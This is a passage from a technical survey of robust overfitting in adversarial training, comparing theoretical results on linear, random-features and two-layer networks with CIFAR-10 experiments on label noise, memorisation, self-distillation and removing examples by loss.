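The two classifiers are equally accurate on clean inputs, but the second has no robustness to adversarial perturbations. In the simulations, robust error closely followed the ratio of the weight vector's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm. Reducing the penalty increased this ratio.

In the classification experiments, regularisation had almost no benefit with a Euclidean attack. This agrees with the earlier result that Euclidean adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training. So even with clean labels, whether interpolation harms a linear classifier depends on the norm of the attack.

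The classification theorem gives the exact limits of clean and robust error for each penalty, provided that ε shrinks like 1/√d. Its formulas require solving an optimisation problem in several scalar variables and are hard to compare by inspection. The evidence that a penalty helps comes from evaluating the formulas numerically and from simulations.

Wrong labels could improve robustness. Donhauser and colleagues flipped an increasing share of the training labels and trained without a penalty. At moderate noise levels, no classifier could fit all the examples under attack, so training no longer ended at the classifier with the largest margin, and robust error fell. A well-chosen ridge penalty gave lower robust error than flipping labels.

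They also looked for the effect in small neural networks trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 3. To remove ambiguous images, they trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units and discarded every image that took any of these networks more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained new networks on 2,000 of the remaining images with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and attacked the test images with a ten-step search. The best checkpoints were still noticeably more robust than the final ones. This makes mislabelled or ambiguous digits an unlikely cause. However, the filter does not guarantee noiseless data, because an image can be easy to fit and still be unusual.

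### Random features and the number of parameters

Adding parameters to a linear model also gives the attacker new input coordinates to perturb. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separated the two effects with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed:

f(x) = Σ θ_ℓ σ(w_ℓ·x), with the sum over ℓ = 1, …, N.

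The vectors w_ℓ have length 1 and random directions, and σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π). Training adjusts only the N output weights θ_ℓ. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels are a linear function x·β plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. The attack can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε and, unlike a consistent perturbation, can change x·β.

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case squared error on n examples without an explicit penalty. In the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion, the attack again adds ε times the model's slope to the absolute error. The slope is nearly the same at almost every input, so the attack affects this nonlinear model much as it affects a linear one. Hassani and Javanmard used this to derive an exact formula for the robust risk. The formula closely matched the results of gradient descent in simulations with d = 100 and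 n = 300.

| Examples per input dimension, n/d | Attack radius ε | Noise variance τ² | Robust risk as N/n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | close to 0 | 0.5 | peaks at N/n = 1, then falls; lowest at infinite width |
| 3 | up to 0.5 | 0 | lowest at a finite N/n above 1, then rises |
| 3 | up to 0.05 | 0.5 | lowest at a finite N/n above 1, then rises |
| 3 | 1 or more | every level tested | rises to a peak beyond N/n = 1, then falls, but stays above the risk of predicting zero |
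| 100 or 1,000 | 0.1 | one of the levels tested | rises over the whole range shown |

More width therefore hurts in several of these settings, including the noiseless one. A stronger attack moves the peak to a larger number of features, and more width helps again past that peak.

The results for ε of 1 or more are weak evidence about useful models, because the attack is at least as strong as the signal. Without noise, the true function x·β has a robust risk of ε², while predicting zero has a risk of 1. The two tie at ε = 1, and above about 1.25 no linear predictor beats predicting zero. An adversarially trained model that does worse than predicting zero here has failed to learn to keep its response to the input near zero.

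The results for weak attacks are more relevant, but they depend on the linear target. With 100 examples per dimension, a model with N/n = 0.1 already has ten features per input coordinate. It can represent a linear function quite well, and more features mainly give it more freedom to fit the training set. In an image classifier, more width may let the network learn something it could not represent before.

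Hassani and Javanmard also discuss an earlier bound that seems to favour width. For certain high-dimensional data, a model that interpolates n examples must have a slope of at least order √(nd/N), so a smooth interpolator needs many parameters. They reply that a robust model need not interpolate, since a smaller model can fit the training set imperfectly and still have a small slope.

### The apparent conflict with image experiments

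In Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet experiments, the wider network was more robust at both the best and the final checkpoint. Hassani and Javanmard say their theory agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that perturbation stability often falls with width. But in Wu and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy rose with width once they retuned the training penalty.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, show that whether interpolation reduces robustness can depend on which errors one counts. In their model, d hidden variables determine the label, and a linear classifier sees p noisy features derived from them. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables without changing the score that determines the label. When p exceeds d, the extra features contain only noise, which the attacker cannot influence.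 A classifier can put weight on these features without becoming easier to attack, which Vilucchio and colleagues relate to the conditions for benign overfitting.

They distinguish the total error under such consistent attacks from the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without the attack but wrong under it. The total is the clean error plus this share. They tuned the penalty and the training radius for robustness and computed both quantities as p/n grew. Over the range they plotted, the total error fell, while the share of inputs lost to the attack stayed flat or rose slightly. The clean error therefore fell by more than that share rose, much as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The usual robust error, which also counts attacks that change the score, stayed flat or rose slightly. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends.

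Both consistent-attack trends reverse at extreme numbers of features. But according to the formulas, the classifier's alignment with the true direction also goes to zero, and its clean error approaches 50%. The share of correct predictions lost to the attack falls partly because there are fewer correct predictions to lose. The reversal is therefore unlikely to describe networks that classify well.

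The studies also vary different quantities:

| Study | What grows | Does the attacker gain input dimensions? | Attack norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donhauser and colleagues, regression | input dimension and parameters together | yes | Euclidean |
| Donhauser and colleagues, classification | input dimension and parameters together | yes | maximum |
| Hassani and Javanmard | random features | no | Euclidean |
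| Vilucchio and colleagues, plotted against p/n | observed features | no | Euclidean or maximum |
| Rice and colleagues, width sweep | all hidden layers | no | maximum |

The results of Donhauser and colleagues do not predict what happens when a network is widened while the images stay fixed. Increasing d in their models makes the learning problem harder and gives the attacker more coordinates to perturb, even before the classifier overfits. Their random-features result is closer to a width sweep because d and n stay fixed, but the model's first layer is not trained. CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images per colour value, and at that ratio the random-features model can do better with few features when the attack is weak. A Wide ResNet learns its features in every layer, so the random-features result is no reason to expect it to become less robust with width.

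The theories and experiments could also cover different parts of a curve. In the random-features model, as width increases, robust risk under strong attacks rises to a peak and then falls. The final robust error of the Wide ResNets also rose and then fell, although their best robust error kept falling. A study that covers only widths beyond such a peak would find that width helps. The resemblance does not show that the two peaks have the same cause, since the random-features formula describes only the end of training, not the best checkpoint.

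### Exact results on adversarial training since 2024

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) made the exact theory of linear classifiers more realistic in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* by letting groups of features differ in how useful and how vulnerable they are. They found that defending the non-robust features during training helps, and that defending all features uniformly works well. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) also gives exact asymptotics for adversarial training, focusing on the choice of penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues recommend penalising the norm dual to the attack norm, which for a maximum-norm attack is the sum of absolute weights. This penalty acts directly on the stray weight that made the second classifier in the 8,000-dimensional example so vulnerable.

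These papers describe the minimiser of the training loss, whereas robust overfitting concerns the path to it. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived a system of differential equations for this path in models that depend on a single linear combination of the inputs and are trained by stochastic gradient descent under Euclidean attacks. As the dimension grows, the robust risk follows a deterministic curve given by these equations.

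For least squares with Gaussian inputs, Sabelli showed that the attack acts like a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty depends on those weights. Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights, although some constant rates do in ordinary least squares without noise.

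Every step in this analysis uses a new example, so robust risk can rise because of an unsuitable learning rate, but not because the model memorises a fixed training set. An exact account of robust overfitting would need the same kind of equations for repeated passes over the same examples.

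## Two-layer networks: a proof of benign overfitting and a proof of memorisation

Most of the theoretical models so far are linear in their trained weights, so they cannot learn new features. Two-layer networks can if their hidden layer is also trained, and theorists have proved opposite results about such networks under adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and Arora showed in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that a two-layer network can fit wrong labels under attack and still be nearly as robust on new inputs as the best possible classifier. Li and Li (2023) proved in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that a two-layer convolutional network, trained on data with only correct labels, can fit its whole training set under attack and classify new clean inputs correctly, but do no better than guessing on new attacked ones.

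### Benign overfitting with a trained hidden layer

Wang, Zhang and Arora used the same kind of data as Chen and colleagues did for linear classifiers. There are two noisy classes with centres μ and −μ in d dimensions, and a small share η of the labels are wrong. Here the label errors need not be independent.

The network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ φ(wₛ·x).

Half of the m output weights aₛ are +1 and the other half −1. They stay fixed while training changes the hidden weights wₛ. The activation φ can be ReLU, leaky ReLU (which keeps a small slope for negative inputs) or a smoothed version of leaky ReLU. The hidden weights start very small and in pairs that cancel, so the untrained network outputs zero everywhere. The first training step uses clean inputs, because no perturbation can change this output. Every later step uses the worst perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε.

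For n training examples and a large constant C, the main conditions are:

- d is at least C times n‖μ‖², and at least C times n²(log n + ε²)
- the share of wrong labels is at most 1/C
- ε is at most ‖μ‖
- for ReLU, ‖μ‖² is at least of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor

With high probability, long enough training then brings the robust training error to zero and the robust training loss below any chosen target. The clean test error comes close to η. If ε is less than c₂√(n/d)‖μ‖², the robust test error is at most

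η + 2 exp( −c₁ (c₂√(n/d)‖μ‖² − ε)² ),

where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants.

The average distance of new inputs from the decision boundary is √(n/d)‖μ‖², up to a constant. In the earlier linear example, with 100 training examples, 100,000 dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 20, this formula gives 12.6, and the actual distance was 8.0. As d grows, the distance shrinks because the network estimates the direction of μ less accurately.

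The proof gives this bound at every step after the first. When label errors are independent, a network that meets the bound can lose little robustness by training longer, as in the linear case.

Much of the proof follows the linear case, including the argument that a few wrong labels cannot dominate training. The weights start so small that they soon consist almost entirely of gradient updates, which keeps the adversarial examples close to the span of the training inputs.

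Wang, Zhang and Arora also question the linear result because Chen and colleagues do not show that their classifier reaches a small robust training error. When the radius is below the largest margin, the convergence theorem for linear adversarial training fills this gap, since the limiting direction classifies every training example correctly under attack.

### A network that leaves the lazy regime but stays nearly linear

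These networks do not stay close to their starting weights, so the earlier theorem on the fragility of lazy networks does not apply to them. Wang, Zhang and Arora proved that the first step alone moves the hidden weights by at least γ‖μ‖/10 times their initial length, where γ is the smallest slope of φ (for ReLU, its slope on positive inputs). With ReLU and ‖μ‖ = 20, that is at least twice the initial length.

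Leaving the lazy regime does not make the network strongly nonlinear, however. Wang, Zhang and Arora describe its training dynamics as nearly linear. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose every hidden unit with output weight +1 has learned the weight vector v, and every unit with output weight −1 has learned −v. For ReLU, φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, so

f(x) = (√m/2) v·x.

This network has learned a feature, the direction v, but it is still a linear classifier. The theorem extends benign overfitting to training outside the lazy regime, on data where a linear classifier would be good enough.

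In synthetic experiments, Wang, Zhang and Arora drew 100 training inputs with Gaussian noise, flipped 10% of the labels and trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units for 1,000 steps. The robust training loss went to zero, while the robust test error settled at the label-noise rate of 10%. The robust test error was larger for weaker signals, higher dimensions and stronger attacks.

They also mapped accuracy against signal strength and dimension, with the attack radius fixed at 0.1‖μ‖. Clean accuracy broke down once d passed a level that grew like ‖μ‖⁴, and robust accuracy once d passed a level that grew like ‖μ‖². Both scalings agree with the bounds, in which clean error depends on n‖μ‖⁴/d and robustness at this radius requires √(n/d)‖μ‖ to exceed a constant.

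The experiments were run well outside the theorem's conditions. The training curves came from runs with 500 to 1,500 dimensions, although the n² in the theorem's requirement on dimension is already 10,000. If all constants were 1, the theorem would also require about four million steps to reduce the robust loss to 0.1 for d = 1,000 and ‖μ‖ = 5. Wang, Zhang and Arora report the same trends on handwritten digits, which do not follow their data model.

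### Images as patches of signal and noise

Li and Li (revised 2025) divide each input X into patches xⱼ of d coordinates. One patch contains the signal yμ, where y is the label. The other patches contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to μ, with variance σ² in each direction. In a photograph of a cat, the signal patch might show its whiskers and the noise patches the background.

Their convolutional network applies the same weight vectors w_r to every patch and raises the results to an odd power q of at least 3:

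f(X) = ½ Σ_r Σ_j (w_r·xⱼ)^q.

Because one patch has only signal and the others only noise, the margin splits into two parts:

y f(X) = ½ [ ‖μ‖^q U + V(X) ].

Here U is the sum of (w_r·μ/‖μ‖)^q over the weight vectors, and it measures how much of the signal the network has learned. V(X) is the sum of (w_r·yxⱼ)^q over the weight vectors and the noise patches. It is large and positive if the network has memorised the noise in X together with its label.

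The training attack can only change the signal patch, and only along μ. It reduces the signal from length ‖μ‖ to ‖μ‖ − ε, so the margin under attack is

½ [ (‖μ‖ − ε)^q U + V(X) ].

In the theorem, ε is so close to ‖μ‖ that the attack leaves only about 1/√d of the signal, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000 that is about 1%. The signal also has a much larger norm than the noise patches.

### How training memorises the noise

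The loss is a weighted average of the losses on clean and attacked examples. Li and Li proved that gradient descent goes through three stages:

1. The network learns the signal until ‖μ‖^q U is of order 1. That is enough to classify clean inputs correctly.
2. The signal part almost stops growing. The loss on clean examples is already fairly small, and attacked examples contain too little signal to teach the network much more about it.
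3. The network lowers the loss on attacked examples by memorising their noise, until V is of order 1 for every training example.

The third stage takes much longer than the first. For q = 3, Li and Li's estimates imply that memorisation takes about n(‖μ‖/(σ√d))³ times as long as learning the signal. With 100 examples and a signal with twice the norm of a noise patch, this factor is about 800, up to constants.

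The network classifies a new clean input correctly because the input contains the full signal. An attack removes almost all of that signal, and the network has not memorised the noise in a new input, so the margin is small and its sign is essentially random. This is why the theorem gives a clean test error close to zero and a robust test error of at least about 50%.

Suppose that q = 3, ‖μ‖ = 10, and the signal adds 4 to the margin of every clean input. Memorised noise adds another 4 on training examples, whereas on new inputs the noise adds a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The table shows this network's margins under the training attack at two radii.

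| | No attack | Radius 1 | Radius 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the remaining signal | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Margin from the signal | 4 | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| Margin of a training example | 8 | 6.9 | 4.004 |
| Margin of a new input | 4 ± 0.1 | 2.9 ± 0.1 | 0.004 ± 0.1 |
| New inputs misclassified | almost none | almost none | about 48% |

Training accuracy is perfect in every column. The overfitting is harmless at radius 1, but at radius 9 the network's robustness on the training set comes almost entirely from noise that new inputs do not share.

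The radius also affects what the network learns. At the same loss, an attacked example's gradient on the signal weights is proportional to the cube of the remaining signal length. An example attacked at radius 1 therefore contributes 73% as much to this gradient as a clean example, and one attacked at radius 9 contributes only 0.1%. At the smaller radius, the network would keep learning the signal and have less need to memorise noise.

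### Limits of the memorisation theorem

Restricting the attack to the signal patch simplifies the proof, but the theorem's small robust training error does not hold for an unrestricted attack of the same radius. In the theorem's limit, the noise patches are short compared with the radius, so an attacker who could change every patch could reverse the noise with a small part of the radius and use the rest to remove the signal. The memorised noise would then push the output towards the wrong label.

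Li and Li tested the theory on 20 synthetic examples, each with two patches of 100 coordinates. The signal part grew first, and after it levelled off, the network memorised the noise. At the end of training, clean test accuracy was 98.5%. Robust accuracy was 100% on the training set but 17.5% on new inputs.

In this experiment, however, the attack radius and the signal length were both 10. An attacker could erase the signal and make the two classes indistinguishable, so no classifier could have had more than 50% robust accuracy. A constant prediction would have reached 50%, and the network did worse. But this result can't show that training missed a usefully robust classifier, because none existed at that radius.

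### Why the conclusions differ

| | Wang, Zhang and Arora | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | added together in the same coordinates | in separate patches |
| Wrong labels | a small share | none |
| Activation | roughly linear for large inputs | odd power of at least 3 |
| Training attack | any direction | along the signal only |
| Radius as a share of the signal | a small constant at most, for the robust test bound | almost 1 |
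| Dimension and sample size | d at least of order n² | n can be any polynomial in d |
| Robust test error | close to the share of wrong labels | at least about 50% |

The perturbation radius explains much of the difference between the two results. In the benign theorem, d must be at least Cn‖μ‖², so the largest radius in the robust bound is always a small fraction of ‖μ‖, whereas Li and Li's attack removes nearly the whole signal. Wrong labels cannot explain the difference, since the harmful result is the one with correct labels.

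The theorems agree where their radii overlap. Wang, Zhang and Arora's training guarantee and clean test bound hold up to ε = ‖μ‖. They also prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% at that radius. Their network would then have zero robust training error, low clean error and high robust error, like Li and Li's.

At radii larger than the small ones covered by the benign overfitting theorem but smaller than ‖μ‖, a network can lose robustness that a better classifier would keep. This happened in the earlier linear example at a radius of half the signal's length.

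The dimension limits how large the perturbation radius can be without doing harm. The proof of benign overfitting requires many more dimensions than examples, but extra dimensions also bring new inputs closer to the decision boundary. Li and Li's proof of memorisation does not require the dimension d to be larger than the number of examples n. In their model, more examples delay memorisation but do not prevent it.

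Patch data alone do not cause harmful overfitting either. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proved that a similar network can overfit benignly when trained without attacks. The closest comparison with attacks is the simplified vision transformer of Zhang and colleagues, which is trained on data with the same patch structure and correct labels. Their proof of benign overfitting limits the radius and requires n(‖μ‖/(σ√d))² to be at least a constant.

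In their experiments, they trained the transformer on 2 to 22 synthetic examples, with an attack radius of only 5% of the signal's length, until the training loss fell below 0.01. A boundary of the predicted form separated high from low test accuracy. With too few examples or too weak a signal, the transformer fitted its training set under attack but did not become robust on new inputs, so a small attack radius is not sufficient for benign overfitting.

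Zhang and colleagues describe their limit on the radius, which is of order ‖μ‖, as almost tight, but the constant multiplying ‖μ‖ must be below 0.71. They give the two classes perpendicular signals instead of opposite ones, so the midpoint between the signals is only ‖μ‖/√2 from each. An attacker with that radius can make the classes indistinguishable.

### Whether memorisation explains lost robustness

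Fu and Wang object that Li and Li's theory does not explain why a network loses robustness it has already gained. They are right about the theorem, which covers only the network at the end of a long training run. Li and Li plotted the signal and noise parts over time for their synthetic data but reported robust test accuracy only at the end.

The stages of the proof nevertheless suggest how the network could gain robustness and then lose it. When the network has learned the signal but not yet memorised the noise, it classifies a new attacked input correctly if the signal left after the attack outweighs the network's random response to the input's noise. This depends on how strong the noise is.

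A rough calculation for q = 3, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, shows both possibilities. It assumes ‖μ‖ = d^0.1, with d^0.3 examples and d^0.3 weight vectors. The attacked signal contributes about d^(−1.5) to the margin in both rows.

| Noise level σ | Response to new noise before memorisation | Response after memorisation | Robust accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^(−0.6) | d^(−1.65) | at least d^(−1.35) | high, then falls to chance |
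| d^(−0.45) | d^(−1.2) | at least d^(−1.2) | near chance throughout |

With weak noise, the signal that survives the training attack is larger than the network's response to new noise at first, but smaller than it after memorisation. Robustness then falls even though the network keeps all the signal it had learned. With stronger noise, the random starting weights already respond too strongly to new noise, and the network never becomes robust. Li and Li's assumptions allow both cases, so their theory could be extended to include a loss of robustness during training, but their theorem does not prove that this happens.

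The theorem also predicts a more complete failure than the image experiments show. The network in the theorem ends at chance accuracy under attack, whereas Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network stayed far above chance. If memorisation caused that network's robust accuracy to fall late in training, it must have affected only some of the images, or weakened the learned features without overriding them.

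In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2026) derived bounds on robust generalisation that change during adversarial training with momentum, an update rule that carries over part of earlier gradients. They tracked the mean and covariance of a probability distribution over the network's weights. Such bounds can suggest when robustness is at risk, but a rising upper bound does not prove that the error itself rises.

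### Good solutions exist, but training may not find them

A sufficiently large network can fit all its adversarial training examples and still generalise well. Shi, Liu and colleagues proved this in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) by constructing such networks. They considered deep ReLU networks and maximum-norm attacks of radius ε on inputs in the cube [0, 1]^d. They assumed that the classes are at least 2ε apart and that the probability of each label differs from one half by more than some ζ at every input.

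The radius must also be less than a sixth of the distance between the two closest training inputs. Infinitely many networks then minimise the adversarial training loss and have a robust error that exceeds the best possible by at most

3K n((4 + 2c)ε)^d,

where c can be any number between 0 and 1, and K measures how unevenly the inputs fill the cube.

The formula has a geometric explanation. To fit a wrong label under attack, the network must give the wrong answer throughout a cube of side 2ε around the mislabelled training input. The network misclassifies a new clean input only if it falls inside such a cube. An attacker can push an input into the cube from up to ε outside it, so the region where attacks succeed has side 4ε and 2^d times the cube's volume. Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order in ε and n, so some extra robust error is unavoidable if the data contain wrong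 labels.

For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, n(4ε)^d is less than 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰, but the bound is useful only if K is moderate. That requires inputs spread fairly evenly over the cube, and real images occupy a tiny part of it. The small value therefore does not imply that robust overfitting on images should be negligible.

The condition on the radius is also harder to check than Shi and colleagues suggest. They argue that it is easy to satisfy in high dimensions, but they base this on a large upper limit on the distance between training inputs rather than a measured distance. They cite a minimum distance of about 0.21 between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, which would allow a radius of up to 0.035, just above 8/255 (0.031). Images of the same class may be closer together, which would reduce the largest allowed radius.

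The required network size depends on how smoothly the label probabilities vary. It is of order ζ^(−d/s) log(1/ζ) + n, where s is roughly the number of derivatives the probability function has. With ζ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the factor ζ^(−d/s) is 10¹⁵³⁶ for s = 2 but 10 for s = 3,072. For extremely smooth problems, a network with only slightly more parameters than training examples is therefore enough.

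Shi and colleagues state that they prove only existence and leave open how an optimiser could find such networks. Their construction for classification uses the true distribution of the data, which a training algorithm does not know. Low training loss doesn't distinguish these networks either, because Li and Li constructed a non-robust network that fits the same training set. It returns the training label within ε of each training input and uses an accurate but fragile classifier everywhere else, so its robust training error is zero and its clean error is low, but its robust test error is high.

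The bad solution can also be much smaller than a robust classifier. If a fragile classifier of moderate size exists, Li and Li's construction adds only about nD parameters for inputs with D coordinates, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a robust classifier needs exponentially many parameters in D. Li and Li suggest that this difference in size may lead adversarial training to memorise.

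Li and Li trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust training accuracy rose from 64.2% at width 1 to 79.8% at width 2, 97.4% at width 5 and 99.6% at width 10. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large at first and narrowed only in the larger networks. On handwritten digits, small networks that could learn the task from clean images predicted a single class after adversarial training. These results show that fitting attacked examples takes more capacity, but they don't show that larger networks memorise because a robust solution would be too big.

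In Li and Li's patch data, a network with a single weight vector along μ ignores the noise completely and resists the training attack at every radius below ‖μ‖, so robustness does not require a large network. Gradient descent learns part of this solution in the first stage, then fits the remaining attacked examples by memorising their noise.

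## Experiments that change the labels, the examples, the data or the training rule

Li and Li's theory describes memorisation in artificial patch data. To learn whether image classifiers lose robustness in the same way, researchers have changed what the classifiers train on and checked whether robust overfitting disappears. The results help to assess three explanations of robust overfitting. In Fu and Wang's account, the effect of the attacks fades and the network returns to the solution that ordinary training would give. In the noise-fitting account, the network becomes fragile by fitting labels that are wrong or too confident. In the memorisation account, it fits details specific to individual training examples, even if every label is correct.

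### Random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained Wide ResNets of width factor 10 on CIFAR-10 training images with random labels, using attacks of radius 8/255. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but standard PGD training, which does equally well on the true labels, failed to converge.

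TRADES succeeded, so the network was large enough, and Dong, Xu and colleagues looked to the gradients to explain why PGD training failed on random labels. When the parameters move slightly, the worst perturbation of an image can change abruptly, which makes the training gradient jump too. They proved that, between two nearby parameter settings, the gradient of the loss under attack can change by up to 2εK more than the gradient of the clean loss does. Here ε is the maximum perturbation size, and K limits how much the clean gradient changes per unit of perturbation. TRADES includes the clean loss, so the network first memorises the clean images and then extends the fit to attacked ones. PGD training also converged on random labels when it started with the clean loss and gradually switched to the loss under attack.

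Networks of practical size can therefore memorise under attack, as the memorisation account requires, but the experiment does not show that they do so when the labels are correct. The failure of PGD training is a problem for Fu and Wang's linearised model at this width, because that model's training residuals go to zero for any labels, including random ones.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) confirmed that fitting wrong labels in ordinary training makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. As the share of random labels grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while clean test error rose much more slowly. This agrees with Hao and Zhang's theorem. But robust overfitting also occurs on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, few of which are plainly wrong, so the noise-fitting explanation needs another source of noise.

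### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, proposed that the attack itself creates label noise. Suppose every careful observer would label a photograph "cat", but the attack makes the image slightly ambiguous, so that one in ten would now choose another class. Adversarial training still uses the label "cat" with full confidence. Across many such images, the training label differs from a careful observer's label 10% of the time. Dong, Liu and Shang count this as 10% label noise, although the original dataset contains no mistakes.

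Their theorem gives a lower bound on the share of noisy labels. With high probability, it is at least

(ε/2)(1 − q) σ_min/L − (ε²/4) σ_max − (a sampling term of order 1/√N),

where N is the number of training examples. The quantity q is the average probability that the training label is right for the clean image. L limits how fast this probability changes with the image, and σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest curvatures of the probability near the training images. For small ε, the noise grows with the attack radius and shrinks as the clean images become less ambiguous.

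The theorem doesn't cover the cat example. If every clean image is unambiguous, q equals 1 and the lower bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees noise only when some images are ambiguous before the attack. It also assumes that the probability of the training label curves upwards in every direction around each image, which is impossible where that probability is at its maximum of 1. The case for the noise account therefore rests mainly on experiments.

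In one experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained classifier, then trained a new Wide ResNet on the fixed perturbed images in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbations had radius 16/255. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random Gaussian noise as large as 80/255.

Overfitting therefore doesn't require attacks that change during training, and perturbing the images isn't enough to cause it. The perturbations in this experiment never faded, which is evidence against fading attacks as the only cause. The result doesn't distinguish noise fitting from memorisation. An attack removes part of what identifies the class, whereas random noise leaves most of it intact. In Li and Li's model, that loss of signal makes the network memorise, even though every label is correct.

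Dong, Liu and Shang also ranked the training images by how confidently an ensemble of networks classified them. Training only on the top-ranked images weakened robust overfitting at 8/255. Chen, Cao and Gu had seen a similar improvement after filtering CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian mixture. The confidence ranking doesn't use a Gaussian mixture, so removing hard images may be enough to produce the improvement.

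### Softer labels

If training labels are too confident for some attacked images, less confident labels should reduce robust overfitting. Dong, Xu and colleagues first checked whether the dataset, rather than the particular network, determines which images are hard. They trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked all training images by their loss under attack. Largely the same images were hard for both networks, and the two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

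They then added temporal ensembling to adversarial training. For each image, the method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions, weighting the old average by 0.9 and the new prediction by 0.1. It also penalizes differences between this average and the network's prediction under attack. This is the TE method from the kernel measurements of Li, Li and colleagues.

Dong, Liu and Shang instead changed the labels. They trained one network adversarially, then trained a second on a mixture of the original labels and the first network's predictions on attacked images, a form of self-distillation. The method has two settings, a temperature T, which flattens the predictions when it is above 1, and the weight λ on the predictions in the mixture. In the calibrated version, they chose both settings so that the first network's softened predictions matched the labels of held-out attacked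 images as well as possible.

The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. Label smoothing lowers the confidence of every label by the same amount.

| Labels | Source | Best (%) | Final (%) | Gap | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 | |
| Label smoothing | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 | 22% |
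| Temporal ensembling | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 | 84% |
| Original | Dong, Liu and Shang | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 | |
| Self-distillation, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | Dong, Liu and Shang | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 | 59% |
| Self-distillation, calibrated (T = 1.47, λ = 0.8) | Dong, Liu and Shang | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 | 96% |

Temporal ensembling and calibrated self-distillation both beat the early-stopped baseline even at their final checkpoints. None of the regularisers that Rice and colleagues ran to the end of training did so. The two methods also avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes with early stopping. With the original labels, clean accuracy was 82.67% at the most robust checkpoint and 84.91% at the end of training.

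Label smoothing had much less effect than the methods that soften each label separately. The noise account predicts this if some images become much more ambiguous under attack than others, but Fu and Wang's end point leads to a similar prediction. That end point is a kernel interpolator, which is linear in its labels, so uniform smoothing scales all its outputs by the same factor and adds the same amount to the output for every class. This leaves the predicted class unchanged, with or without an attack, so robust accuracy stays the same.

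The success of temporal ensembling is also ambiguous evidence, because penalising departures from earlier predictions slows memorisation as well as noise fitting. The calibrated labels are better evidence for the noise account. Dong, Liu and Shang chose T and λ by how well the labels fitted held-out attacked images, without using the second network's robust accuracy. When they varied each setting in turn, the chosen values also reduced robust overfitting most.

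### Removing examples by their loss

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to hard images, which have a large loss under attack. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion by removing examples while training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Robust overfitting persisted when they removed large-loss examples at around epoch 100, just before it normally begins, but disappeared when they removed small-loss examples from the start of training.

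Some of the small-loss examples already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, while the others reached one only later. The second group caused most of the overfitting.

The two papers may be describing some of the same images at different times, since an image that is hard at epoch 100 has a small loss once the network has memorised it. This doesn't fully reconcile them, because removing the hardest images at epoch 100 should have helped if they were the main cause of robust overfitting. The main cause may instead be moderately hard images, which the network can fit after the learning rate drops.

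Dong, Xu and colleagues tested co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other and leave out those that seem mislabelled, usually the ones with a large loss. Co-teaching reduced the gap under AutoAttack from 5.90 to 1.11 points. Leaving out large-loss examples thus seems to help under some conditions, although co-teaching also changes other parts of training.

To avoid discarding data, Yu and colleagues developed two methods that make the small-loss examples harder to fit. On CIFAR-10, both apply to examples with a loss below 1.5, so the network gives the correct class a probability above 22%. One method scales the loss of each such example up to 1.5, which amounts to a higher learning rate for that example. The other shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss of these examples and computes the training gradient at the shifted weights.

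| Training | PGD, best → final (%) | Gap | AutoAttack, best → final (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.29 → 44.43 | 7.86 | 47.99 → 42.08 | 5.91 |
| Loss scaling | 56.90 → 56.87 | 0.03 | 28.12 → 26.93 | 1.19 |
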